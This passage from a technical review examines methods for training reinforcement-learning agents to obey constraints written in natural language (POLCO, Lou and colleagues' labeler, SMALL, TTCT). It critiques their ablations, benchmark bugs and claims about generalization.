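| | Rule-based | 95.86% | 65.49% | 91.36% |
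| Squared error of the budget | POLCO | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| | Rule-based | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

On budgetary and sequential rules, the neural network's masks were less than half a percentage point better than those based on word statistics. Interpreting a new wording apparently depended mostly on spotting the name of the terrain, so the success with new wordings is less impressive as language understanding. The network had a clear advantage on relational rules, which also require identifying the right distance, but it still mislabeled nearly one cell in five.

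A squared error of 0.21 on budgets is a typical error of slightly less than half a visit, while the rule-based reader was typically off by almost a full visit. The budget errors for the other two kinds of rule mean little, because their correct budget was always zero.

The preprint also reports the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden cell receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was 98% for budgetary rules, 91% for relational rules and 97% for sequential rules, so the network had learned to do much more than leave the map blank. Yang and colleagues also show an example of a sequential rule, where the predicted probabilities stay near zero until the agent visits grass and then rise at the newly forbidden cells.

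### Taking POLCO apart

To find out which parts of the policy's input mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used the true masks and budgets here, so mistakes by the interpreter could not affect the result. They only did this for budgetary rules. With a budget of zero, the preprint reports:

| Version | Reward | Excess violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Without the constraint mask | 3.9 | 2.5 |
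| Without the budget mask | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Without the second copy of the budget | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The final paper reports that violations rise by 66.67% without the constraint mask, which matches the increase from 1.5 to 2.5. This is probably because the budget mask starts as all zeros when the budget is zero, so an agent without the constraint mask can't tell which terrain is forbidden until it has stepped on it once. That would add one violation per episode, which is about the increase in the table. With a budget of 4, the version without the constraint mask stayed further under the limit than the full model did, so the 66.67% increase is not a general effect.

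The paper also reports that the full model averages 5.12% more reward and 2.22% fewer violations. These figures appear to compare the full model with its closest competitor on each measure, averaged over the three budgets. The reward figure is consistent with a comparison to the version without the budget mask, and the violation figure with a comparison to the version without the second copy of the budget. Differences this small are hard to interpret without error bars.

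The full model, which had perfect masks, still had 1.5 excess violations, compared with 1.9 for POLCO, which used its own predicted masks. If the two runs are comparable, misreading the sentence accounts for only about 0.4 of POLCO's excess violations, so even a perfect interpreter would have removed only about a fifth of them for this kind of rule.

The learning curves in the supplement show POLCO's reward rising during training while it approximately satisfies the constraints. Yang and colleagues write that it satisfies them throughout, which is too strong given the evaluation results with a budget of zero. The same network trained for reward alone kept violating the constraints, and the fixed-penalty version's reward hardly improved.

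### Two rules at once

In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the agent several evaluation sentences in the same episode and added the predicted masks together. The policy had trained with only one rule at a time and received no fine-tuning. The reward stayed the same as in training. POLCO earned more reward and had fewer violations than the baselines, while the constrained fusion network did worse on both.

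This is probably the best evidence that the mask works as an interface, because the policy can treat two forbidden terrains like one larger forbidden region. Adding the masks works best when the forbidden regions don't overlap. If the rules are to stay two steps away from both lava and water, some floor cells may lie near both, and addition gives them a 2, a value the policy did not see in training. Different budgets are also hard to combine. Yang and colleagues note that the budget mask could hold a different budget for each terrain, but the policy also receives the budget as a single number, and they do not explain how to get that number from two budgets.

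### Faults in the benchmark

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) describe three faults they found in the original HazardWorld code when they adapted it for language-model agents.

The most serious problem concerns relational rules. The code records a violation only when the agent steps onto the forbidden terrain, not when it comes too close. A rule to stay two steps away from water therefore has the same effect as a rule to stay one step away. The preprint's results are consistent with this. A random walker should break a distance rule much more often than a simple ban, since the forbidden area is larger, yet its excess violations were 19.1 for relational rules and 17.8 for budgetary ones. If the published results came from this code, POLCO's perfect score on relational rules shows only that it stayed off the forbidden terrain, not that it kept the required distance.

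The original code also mishandles rules of the form "no lava before water", because the ban never ends, even after the agent has visited the water. Cui and colleagues say that earlier results for such rules should be "interpreted with caution". The fault may have little effect on POLCO's results, because the crowdworkers' prompt for sequential rules covered only terrain that becomes dangerous after a trigger.

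The third fault is that fixing the random seed does not reproduce the same scenario. The differences should mostly average out over thousands of maps, but comparing two agents on identical maps will be difficult.

### What remained untested

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also tested trained agents beyond new random maps, on LavaWall, a map whose only hazard is lava. The unfamiliar arrangement of this familiar hazard made POLCO noticeably less safe. With a budget of zero, it made 2.9 excess visits, compared with 1.9 on HazardWorld maps. With a budget of 4, it exceeded the limit by 1.8, although it had stayed under that limit on the HazardWorld maps. It still beat most baselines, but the fixed-penalty agent had no violations with a zero budget and a better combined score.

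Later users of HazardWorld have changed the benchmark rather than rerun POLCO on it. Lou and colleagues wrote 20 new constraints and added a layout filled with lava except for one winding path. Dong and colleagues wrote over 200 rules about whole episodes and ended each episode at the first violation. Both compared their methods with standard algorithms that had access to the true cost, so neither independently checks the original results. Cui and colleagues built a fixed set of 30 training and 30 test scenarios. Both halves use the same combinations of terrain and limits, so the set tests new layouts under familiar rules, as the original split did.

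Lou and colleagues argue that POLCO's interpreter cannot handle new constraints because it was trained with supervised learning. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on POLCO.

POLCO learned the meaning of words only from its training sentences. It could link "lava" to lava cells because the correct masks paired the two thousands of times. If a rule mentions "ice" and that word never appeared in training, the network has no useful representation of it and no examples of ice cells to connect it with.

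## What changed when pretrained language models began to read the rules?

A network pretrained on a large body of text already has a useful representation of "ice". Lou and colleagues used such representations to build a cost labeler that needs no labeled masks. It compares two short texts, the rule and a description of what the agent is doing, and reports a violation when they are close enough in meaning.

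### A violation as a similarity score

The labeler works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model that writes text in reply to a prompt, condenses the rule into a short statement of what it forbids.
2. A small sentence encoder, pretrained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, turns this statement into an embedding h_c.
3. A descriptor, which is a program with hand-written templates, turns the agent's observation and action into a sentence. The same encoder turns that sentence into an embedding h_o.
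4. The labeler compares the two embeddings and outputs a cost.

$$\hat c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c, h_o) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold T is 0.4 in the gridworld and 0.55 in the robot task. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the agent with this predicted cost instead of the ground-truth cost. The policy network also takes h_c as input, so it can behave differently under different rules.

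The condensing step is for rules whose wording would mislead the encoder. One rule in a later benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives the agent magic shoes for walking on lava and meadow, then adds, "But you cannot swim." The rule forbids water without mentioning it, so its embedding could easily be closer to a description of lava than to one of water. Condensing the rule to something like "avoid water" removes the problem. Without this step, Lou and colleagues' agent broke the rules about twice as often.

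Suppose the condensed rule is "avoid lava" and the threshold is 0.4. With similarity scores invented for illustration, the labeler might produce these costs:

| Description | Similarity | Predicted cost | Correct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is on lava | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is next to lava | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent is on grass | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a false alarm. A threshold of 0.55 would remove it but might also miss real violations that score slightly lower. Lou and colleagues give two thresholds but no method for choosing them. Checking a threshold requires examples with known answers, so the ground-truth cost may have played some part in setting them, even though the policy never learned from it.

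Similarity works for "avoid lava" because the forbidden scene contains lava, but a scene would probably match "stay on the path" most closely when the agent is obeying the rule. The labeler also has no memory, so it can't enforce visit limits or sequential rules. Lou and colleagues' tasks mostly avoid these difficulties because each rule is to keep away from one kind of hazard.

### Fine-tuning on pairs of rules

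Before training the agent, Lou and colleagues fine-tune the encoder so that rules with the same meaning get similar embeddings. They use a contrastive loss on pairs of condensed rules:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\Big(Y_i - \cos(h_{c_1}^i, h_{c_2}^i)\Big)^2$$

Here Y is 1 if the two rules forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. A pair with a similarity of 0.7 adds ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 to the sum if both rules forbid lava. If one forbids lava and the other forbids water, the same similarity adds ½ × 0.7² = 0.245, more than five times as much. The second case is probably common at first, because a general-purpose encoder tends to place all short warnings about terrain fairly close together.

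Someone has to supply the values of Y, so the method uses some supervision, though far less than POLCO did. Each task has 20 rules, which make 190 different pairs, and labeling each rule with the hazard it forbids determines Y for every pair. Fine-tuning takes only 10 rounds of 128 pairs.

Lou and colleagues measured the effect in the grid layout with randomly scattered hazards. In the table, precision is the share of violations reported by the labeler that were real, recall is the share of real violations that it reported, and F1 combines the two into one score.

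| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Without fine-tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

For every 1,000 real violations, the fine-tuned labeler misses 20 and raises about 111 false alarms. The labeler without fine-tuning misses 134 and raises about 125, so fine-tuning mostly helps by catching violations that would otherwise go unpunished. This improvement is a little surprising, since the training pairs contain only rules, not scene descriptions. Perhaps fine-tuning makes the embedding depend more on which hazard a sentence names and less on its tone and grammar, which would also bring "avoid lava" closer to "the agent is on lava".

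The scores are weaker evidence of an ability to read English than they seem, because GPT-3.5 simplifies the rule and the descriptor names the terrain before the encoder is used. A program that looks for the same terrain word in both texts might also have done well, as word statistics mostly did against POLCO, but Lou and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

### Where pretraining helped

The main experiments used two grid layouts and a robot task with four types of hazard, at three levels with 8, 16 and 24 hazards in total. Lou and colleagues compared their agent, which used predicted costs, with plain PPO, which ignores costs, and with two agents that had the true costs: PPO-Lagrangian and, on the robot task, CPO. Their agent learned to be about as safe as the agents with true costs, and safer on some tasks. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made it more cautious.

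On the scattered layout, the constrained agents even earned more reward than plain PPO. The reward for each object shrinks over time, and an episode ends when the agent has found everything, so finishing quickly raises the reward and leaves less time to break the rule.

The most informative experiment replaced the pretrained sentence encoder with an LSTM, the kind of network that POLCO used. The LSTM received the same 10 rounds of contrastive training, and GPT-3.5 still condensed the rules, but the LSTM labeled so badly that the agent's training collapsed. An LSTM had been good enough for the agent described earlier because that agent learned from the true cost and needed the embedding only to identify which rule applied.

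These two uses of an embedding have different requirements. To inform a policy, the embedding only has to differ from rule to rule. If lava rules produce one list of numbers and water rules another, the policy can learn from the true costs, by trial and error, how to act for each list. The lists could be arbitrary codes, like the zeros with a single 1 in POLCO's robot version.

A labeler gets no such correction. It has to place a rule close to the description of a scene that breaks it, but the two are different kinds of sentence and fine-tuning never pairs them, so the connection has to come from pretraining. Pretraining therefore helped produce the cost, but mattered much less for telling the policy which rule was in force.

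The comparison puts the LSTM at a disadvantage, however, because the LSTM trained on at most 1,280 pairs of rules, while the preprint version of POLCO's interpreter had about a million labeled views. The experiment shows that pretraining can substitute for a large amount of labeled data, but not that a network trained from scratch could never do the same task.

### SMALL adds a yes-or-no question

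Wang and colleagues extended the approach to several agents that learn together. Their 2026 system, SMALL (Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with natural Language constraints), also uses a language model to condense each rule and a descriptor to put each agent's situation into words, then embeds both texts. They prompt the model to condense each rule into one clear sentence, replace synonyms with standard terms, and match the templates for what agents can observe.

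SMALL fine-tunes its encoder on triplets of rules instead of pairs. Each triplet has a rule l₁, a rule l₂ that means much the same, and an unrelated rule l₃. With a distance based on cosine similarity, written d here, the loss for one triplet is

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha + d(l_1,l_2) - d(l_1,l_3)\big)$$

where α is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5, two rules about blue circles are 0.2 apart, and a rule about collisions is 0.4 from the first. The loss is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, and it falls to zero once the collision rule is at least 0.7 away. The loss in Lou and colleagues' method pulls every pair toward a similarity of exactly 0 or 1, whereas this one only requires related rules to be closer than unrelated ones by some margin.

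The larger change is in the cost. SMALL also gives the rule and the description to a second language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has only about 0.6 billion parameters, and asks whether the agent has violated the rule. The answer becomes a flag v, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The cost is

$$\hat c = v \cdot \max(0, s)$$

where s is a score that rises with the similarity of the two embeddings. The similarity indicates whether the situation is relevant to the rule, and the flag decides whether it is a violation. An agent standing next to lava may therefore get a high similarity and still no cost, provided the small model answers correctly. Lou and colleagues had also tried asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, without the similarity score, and got worse results than with their own labeler.

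This also makes the cost a fraction, so a budget no longer counts violations. If a typical violation scores 0.6, a budget of 3 allows five violations. Two wordings of the same rule could also lead to different penalties for the same act, although condensing the wordings first should reduce the difference.

The agents learn with MAPPO or HAPPO, which extend PPO to several agents, with a Lagrange multiplier added. Wang and colleagues tested them on their own benchmark, LaMaSafe, which has three environments. In the grid environment, each agent looks for its own ball among lava, water and grass. In the robot environment, simulated robots (a point, a car or a four-legged "ant") travel to targets among blue circles and green vases. In the driving environment, five learning cars share a highway with five others for 50 steps.

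The driving environment uses Rules 264, 265, 267 and 268 of the UK Highway Code. The cars earn reward for avoiding crashes and for driving at 20 to 30 meters per second. The cost is 1 for breaking the rule and 5 for a crash. Traffic rules are a harder test than most earlier constraints because they are often conditional. Under "keep left unless overtaking", an example from the paper's introduction, the same position on the road can be legal or illegal depending on what the car is doing, so naming an object isn't enough. SMALL had markedly lower violation costs than its baselines on all four rules, especially 264 and 267. In some cases it earned about 10–15% less reward. It did not eliminate violations in any of the environments.

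### The Ant experiments

The most detailed results come from one robot task, with two ants and few obstacles. They are averages over three runs.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, with no cost signal | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| SMALL with random rule embeddings | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| SMALL without fine-tuning | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| SMALL without the language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
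| SMALL without the descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no flag | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL cut the cost by 74% and lost about 7% of the reward. The HAPPO agents received the rule's embedding as an input, but nothing penalized them for breaking the rule. The gap between the first two rows therefore measures how much a roughly correct cost helps compared with no cost. A 2024 preprint of the paper has a more demanding comparison, with four ants, many obstacles and baselines that learned from the ground-truth cost. In that comparison, Wang and colleagues found that most versions of SMALL did about as well as the baselines or slightly worse, which is better evidence that the predicted cost is a good substitute for the ground-truth cost.

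The result with random embeddings, which Wang and colleagues treat as confirmation that SMALL understands language, has a simpler explanation. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any text embedding, so their cosine similarity is close to zero. If the random vector also went into the cost formula, as it seems to have done, the predicted cost would have been close to zero even when the small model correctly answered yes, and the agents would have been almost unconstrained. A more convincing test would have been to replace the rule with one about vases and see whether the ants began to avoid vases and walk through blue circles.

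The last row of the table shows why the flag is needed. Without it, every situation that resembles the rule has a cost, even a harmless one, and the agents become so cautious that they lose more than half their reward.

The meaning of "without the language model" is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe this version as relying on the encoder alone, which sounds the same as removing the flag, yet its cost is more than twice that of the version without the flag. The preprint describes the change as removing the "decoder", its term for the type of model that both condenses the rule and checks for violations. This version therefore probably used uncondensed rules, which would make its higher cost consistent with what Lou and colleagues found about condensing.

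With three runs and spreads this wide, the table can't rank the components reliably. SMALL's cost varies by 4.2 around an average of 5.8, a range that overlaps with that of the version without a descriptor. It is also unclear which model produced the ablation figures, because the preprint reports the same figures, to one more decimal place, but names Llama3-8B as the model that answers the yes-or-no question. Every reward in the table is positive, although the final paper defines the robot's reward as minus its distance from the target, which can never be positive.

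### Many sentences, few rules

LaMaSafe's rules vary much more in wording than in meaning. The preprint lists 83 sentences for the grid, and each forbids water and collisions with other robots, and permits lava and grass (or at least implies that the agent can handle them). The 86 sentences for the robots all forbid the blue circles and collisions. Wang and colleagues say they designed them this way to simplify the cost calculation. The first 50 of these are literal, and the other 36 are metaphors, such as "Do not walk where the sky sleeps."

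So an agent that ignored the sentence and always avoided blue circles would score perfectly. HazardWorld ruled out this shortcut by changing the forbidden terrain from episode to episode. One of the two grid layouts is full of lava except for a single safe path, and is difficult only if a rule forbids lava. But if the experiments used exactly the sentences listed for the grid, agents on this map had to avoid only each other, not the lava.

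The metaphors are in a way a severe test of language understanding, since a person told to avoid "the whispers of the still sky" would have no idea what to do without first seeing a list of the objects in the room. But SMALL's condensing prompt contains templates for what agents can observe, so the language model only has to pick the most likely hazard from a short list.

| Test | Texts | What they forbid | Texts held out from the agent's training |
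|---|---|---|---|
| HazardWorld grid | 984 | one of three terrains, with visit limits, distances or triggers | 197 |
| HazardWorld robot | 2,381 | one of five obstacles, with similar conditions | 476 |
| Lou and colleagues, grid | 20 | one of three terrains | none reported |
| Lou and colleagues, robot | 20 | one of four hazards | none reported |
| LaMaSafe grid | 83 | water and collisions | none reported |
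| LaMaSafe robot | 86 | blue circles and collisions | none reported |
| LaMaSafe driving | four Highway Code rules | breaches of that rule and crashes | none reported |

By this measure, the evaluations became easier as the language models became stronger. Yang and colleagues at least tested new wordings of known rules. Lou and colleagues' grid had 20 rules for three terrains, or about seven wordings per terrain, and the agent trained on all of them.

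The SMALL preprint even claims that its results prove the method understands descriptions it has "never encountered before". This claim seems to rest on the encoder's fine-tuning rules coming from a separate set. But the sets can't have been entirely separate, because the first two rules in the preprint's example of a fine-tuning triplet are word for word the opening sentences of the first two entries in the robot list. Even a strict separation would only have tested new wordings, since every entry in the list states the same rule.

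Neither paper tests the expected benefit of pretraining, the ability to handle a hazard like ice that never came up in training. One could test this with little extra work by fine-tuning the encoder on rules about lava and water, adding ice to the map and a line about ice to the descriptor, and measuring how often the labeler is right. The untuned encoder reached an F1 of 87.0% without training on any of the terrains, which suggests that the labeler might do reasonably well. The policy, however, would receive a rule embedding it had not encountered, so it might need further training with the predicted cost before it avoided ice.

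### What the descriptor does

Both systems avoid a hand-written cost function but depend on a hand-written description of the state. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues list the few templates used for the grid. When the agent is on water, the text is "Agent is on a water tile. Hazard detected!" When it is beside water, a similar text ends with "Hazard nearby!" The other two templates cover safe tiles and being next to a ball.

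With three kinds of terrain, these templates can produce only eight different descriptions. To label every step of every episode under a given rule, the language models therefore have to answer eight questions, which a person could do in under a minute. The correct answer is yes for only one of them.

The descriptor replaces a hand-written cost function that looks up the agent's tile and returns 1 if it is water. The descriptor looks up the same tile but prints a sentence saying that it is water. Of the four steps from a written rule to a cost, the descriptor does all of the second, finding the things the rule refers to, and much of the third, deciding whether the agent has broken the rule. The language models mostly do the first, working out from the rule that water is the hazard.

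A descriptor still saves work because it covers every rule about the things it mentions, in any wording, whereas each rule would otherwise need its own cost function. If the descriptor already mentions grass, for example, a new rule banning grass requires no new code.

The difficulty is that the templates limit which rules the system can enforce, however good the language model is:

- The grid's templates do not mention other robots. Every one of the 83 grid sentences forbids collisions, but going by these templates, the labeler has no way to notice one.
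- "Hazard detected!" appears for lava as well as water, including under rules that say lava is safe. Whoever wrote the template had already decided what counts as a hazard, and the language model has to disregard that decision.
- The descriptions cover a single moment and do not include speed. This excludes "Move slowly near the vase" and any rule that depends on earlier events.

Distances cause a less obvious problem. In the robot task, the simulator counts a violation when a robot's edge comes within one meter of the center of a blue circle. A typical rule says to avoid all contact with blue circles, and the descriptor reports something like a hazard zone three meters to the north. A distance of 0.8 meters should count as a violation, but neither text contains the one-meter limit, so the language model has to judge violations without it. The limit exists only in the ground-truth cost function,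 which the method was designed to do without.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptor is "inherently hand-engineered" and brittle when the observation format or the sensors change. Their ablation understates how much the system depends on hand-engineering. LaMaSafe first translates the simulator's numbers into words, and the descriptor then extracts the important parts. The "without the descriptor" condition removes only the second stage, so the language models still received text that a hand-written program produced.

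POLCO needed the simulator's ground truth only to train its interpreter, whereas a descriptor needs the relevant facts about the state at every step of policy training. After training, Lou and colleagues' policy can act without a descriptor because it takes in only the observation and the rule's embedding. On a physical robot, though, training or retraining with this method would require a perception system that could already identify nearby objects and measure their distances.

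### Doing without the descriptor

Alternatively, a language model can write the cost function. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) prompts a model with descriptions of the rule and the observation, and requests a Python function that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The prompt also includes an instruction to be "a little more conservative" and count some near misses as unsafe. The resulting function is fast, and a programmer can inspect it for mistakes such as a missing one-meter limit, which is much harder with an embedding. Someone still has to explain in the prompt what each number in the observation means. This takes less engineering than writing templates, but the method suits robots with a few well-understood sensors better than robots with cameras.

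Lou and colleagues mention captioning models as another way to produce the text. A captioner could describe camera images, but it would have to include the detail that the rule depends on. A caption like "a robot in a room with blue circles" leaves out whether the robot is touching the circles.

Other systems skip the text description and work from images. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built a safety filter for robot arms that steps in when the main policy is about to do something unsafe. The filter is conditioned on a rule in words, and they tested it on picking and placing objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks. It reduced violations and transferred partially to new rules from the families it was trained on. This is a more informative test of generalization than Lou and colleagues or Wang and colleagues ran, and their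 papers might lead one to expect better than partial transfer. Such a filter still has to learn from some signal which situations break a rule, so removing the descriptor does not by itself remove the need for labels.

Another approach uses a frozen vision-language model during training, as in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether such models respond to the hazard itself. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) argues that one safety score of this kind mainly reflects the captions used for comparison.

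None of these changes gives the labeler a memory. Dong and colleagues addressed both that problem and the descriptor by training a network to match the agent's whole history with the text of the rule.

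## How can a system judge rules about a whole history of events?

Suppose an agent has 10 health points, loses 3 each time it touches lava, and must not die. It can touch lava three times and survive with 1 point. The fourth touch kills it and breaks the rule. The agent's view may be the same at the fourth touch as at the first, so a labeler needs memory to tell them apart.

The labeler can store a short summary instead of the whole history. For this rule, the summary is the remaining health, which is always 10, 7, 4, 1 or used up. For "do not touch lava after grass", it is whether the agent has been on grass. A system can learn to build the summary from examples, or someone can write it as a state machine with a few states.

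The health-point rule comes from Dong and colleagues, whose system learns the summary. The system, TTCT (Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator), judges the agent's trajectory, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. It uses one model for every kind of rule, including the sequential rules for which POLCO needed an extra LSTM.

### Matching a trajectory to the rule it breaks

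TTCT has two encoders. A causal transformer, a network whose output at each step depends only on that step and earlier ones, summarizes the trajectory up to step t as a list of 512 numbers, H_t. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the rule into a list L of the same length. The score is their cosine similarity, multiplied by a scale factor that the system learns:

$$\text{sim}_t = e^{\alpha}\,\frac{H_t \cdot L}{\lVert H_t\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

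A high score is supposed to mean that the trajectory has broken the rule. Dong and colleagues train the encoders on pairs of a trajectory and a rule, with each trajectory ending at the step T when the agent first breaks the rule. Training takes 194 pairs at a time and compares every trajectory with every rule. The contrastive loss raises the scores of matching combinations and lowers the rest, much as CLIP's training does for images and captions.

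Unlike an image in CLIP, a trajectory often has several correct matches. An agent that steps on water and then lava breaks both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". The loss therefore compares the model's scores with a target that counts every broken rule as a match, not just the one in the original pair.

This loss uses only the final summary H_T, so it doesn't teach the model when the violation happened. A within-trajectory loss does that. It converts the scores at the T steps into shares p_t that add up to one, and rewards the model for giving the last step the largest share:

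$$\mathcal{L}_{WT} = -\frac{1}{T}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t) + \log p_T\Big], \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\text{sim}_t}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}_k}}$$

Take the rule "do not touch lava after grass" and a four-step trajectory. The scores and costs below are invented.

| Step | Agent stands on | Score | Share p | TTCT's cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lava | 1 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | grass | 2 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0 |
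| 3 | floor | 2 | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | lava | 5 | 0.895 | 1 | 1 |

Here the within-trajectory loss is 0.055. An untrained model that gave all four steps the same score would have a loss of 0.562. The agent is on lava at both steps 1 and 4, but the model can score them differently because H_4 depends on the visit to grass.

### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

Under the ground-truth cost, the agent in this example gets no feedback until step 4, and has to work out through trial and error that the grass at step 2 made the lava dangerous. TTCT therefore also gives a cost to steps that haven't broken the rule:

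$$\hat c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}_t \ge \beta \\ \sigma\big(F(\sigma(\text{sim}_t)\,H_t,\; L)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold β determines what counts as a violation, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and F is a small trained layer. With a threshold of 4, only the last step in the table is a violation. The other costs come from F, which takes the rule and the trajectory summary as inputs, and are scaled by how well the two match.

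No one has correct answers for these intermediate costs. Dong and colleagues train F to make them add up to a total for the episode, Ĉ, which another small layer predicts from the text of the rule alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CA} = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t - \hat C(y)\Big)^2$$

where y is the rule. This is a weak requirement, because both sides are the model's own predictions. If Ĉ is 0.30, the three early costs in the table satisfy it perfectly, but so would 0.10 for every step. Nothing in the loss says that grass should cost more than floor. If the costs end up in sensible places, it must be because the summaries already separate risky steps from harmless ones.

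In three hand-picked published examples, the costs that TTCT assigned mostly fit the rules. Under a rule that takes away 3 health points for lava and 2 for grass, lava had the higher cost, and costs rose as the agent's health ran low. Under a limit of eight touches, the eighth had the highest cost of those allowed. Under a rule that forbids one terrain once the agent has stepped on another, the cost rose when the agent stepped on the first terrain and when it walked toward the one that was now forbidden.

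The policy needs a memory too, since an agent with 1 health point left should behave differently from one with 10. TTCT provides this memory through a second copy of its two encoders, which continues to train along with the policy, while the copy that computes the cost stays frozen.

### Where the training pairs came from

Dong and colleagues present TTCT as a replacement for hand-written cost functions, with text as the training signal. To get the text, they recorded an agent moving at random and ran a descriptor that used templates to describe its trajectories. But producing a usable pair of trajectory and text requires knowing which rule the agent broke and at which step it first did so, which is the same information as the ground-truth cost in a different form. The contrastive loss also requires a yes-or-no label for each combination of trajectory and rule, which comes to 37,636 labels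 for a batch of 194.

Unlike the labelers of Lou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, TTCT needs the descriptor only for its training data. While the policy trains, TTCT works directly from the agent's observations and actions, though in the grid these observations are still labeled cells rather than camera images.

On test pairs, TTCT caught 98% of violations, and 81% of the violations it reported were real. For every 1,000 real violations, it would miss about 18 and raise about 234 false alarms. Its accuracy was also 98%, but together these figures imply that only about 8% of the pairs were violations, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. The area under the curve, also 0.98, is more informative than accuracy.

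The test set was a random 20% of the trajectory-rule pairs, so the same sentence could appear in training with one trajectory and in the test with another. The test therefore measures performance on new trajectories under familiar rules. As described, it also compares complete trajectories with rules, so it doesn't directly measure whether TTCT picks the right moment.

### Up to four times fewer violations

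The experiments used a version of HazardWorld's grid and a robot navigation task, with over 200 rules in four categories. Three categories match HazardWorld's original budgetary, relational and sequential rules. The fourth, mathematical rules, requires arithmetic, such as tracking health points that lava and grass reduce and water restores.

Dong and colleagues trained each of three constrained algorithms twice, once with the true cost and once with TTCT's. The algorithms were PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID, and FOCOPS. CPPO-PID is Stooke and colleagues' method for damping the multiplier's swings. FOCOPS computes an ideal constrained update and then finds the closest policy the network can represent. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

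| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT without cost assignment | Full TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71 / 0.61 | 2.57 / 0.56 | 2.70 / 0.28 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.00 / 0.40 | 2.00 / 0.52 | 2.01 / 0.28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53 / 0.58 | 0.79 / 0.43 | 1.52 / 0.48 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 0.26 | −0.62 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 / 0.35 | −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
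| Robot, FOCOPS | −0.63 / 0.41 | −0.63 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.10 |

Agents trained with full TTCT had fewer violations than agents trained with the true cost in all six comparisons, with about the same reward or better. The reported reduction of "up to 4.0x" comes from the last row, where violations fell from 0.41 to 0.10. The other ratios range from 1.2 to 3.2. The 4.0x reduction is not very impressive because its baseline, FOCOPS with the true cost, did worse than plain PPO, which has no constraint and had violations in 32% of robot episodes. The best grid agents still broke their rule in 28% of episodes.

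### Can a predicted cost really beat the true one?

TTCT's imperfect copy of the true cost trained safer agents than the true cost did, probably because it gave feedback throughout each episode. The true cost was 0 at every step until the agent broke its rule, when it became 1 and the episode ended. Dong and colleagues also blame this sparsity for the poor results with the true cost.

The ablation supports this. Averaged over the six rows, the violation rate was 0.44 with the true cost, 0.40 with TTCT's violation detector alone, and 0.24 with cost assignment added. So about four fifths of the improvement came from adding costs before the violation. Without these earlier costs, TTCT did worse than the true cost in two of the six rows.

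The experiment lacks an obvious baseline, a dense version of the true cost. A program that already counts touches of lava could just as easily add a small cost for each touch. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that dense feedback helps, but not that a language model judges better than a hand-written check.

Two other differences may have contributed. The intermediate costs count toward the budget, so if both agents had the same budget, the one with TTCT was under a stricter constraint. It is also unclear from the description of the baselines whether the agents with the true cost had the second pair of encoders as a memory. Without that memory, they could not have told a safe step onto lava from a fatal one.

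It is also unclear what ended episodes during training with TTCT. Dong and colleagues write that this training did not use their hand-written violation checks, yet they also say the agent aims to avoid early termination. If the checks did end those episodes, the agents also learned about true violations from the reward they lost.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), which uses no text, learns a cost for each step from a single accept-or-reject label on the whole trajectory. Its network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. For example, factors of 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.1 give a product of 0.09 and costs of 0, 0.105, 0 and 2.303. Training pushes the product toward the true label, whereas TTCT's intermediate costs are not tied to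 a label in this way.

Low and colleagues compared this learned cost with a true cost that was already dense. In their main comparison, their agents stayed under the limit on all eight robot tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost exceeded it on three but earned more reward on seven. The learned cost mostly made agents more cautious and somewhat reduced their reward. This result is less surprising than TTCT's, and it fits the view that much of TTCT's advantage came from being compared with a sparse signal.

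### The LavaWall transfer test

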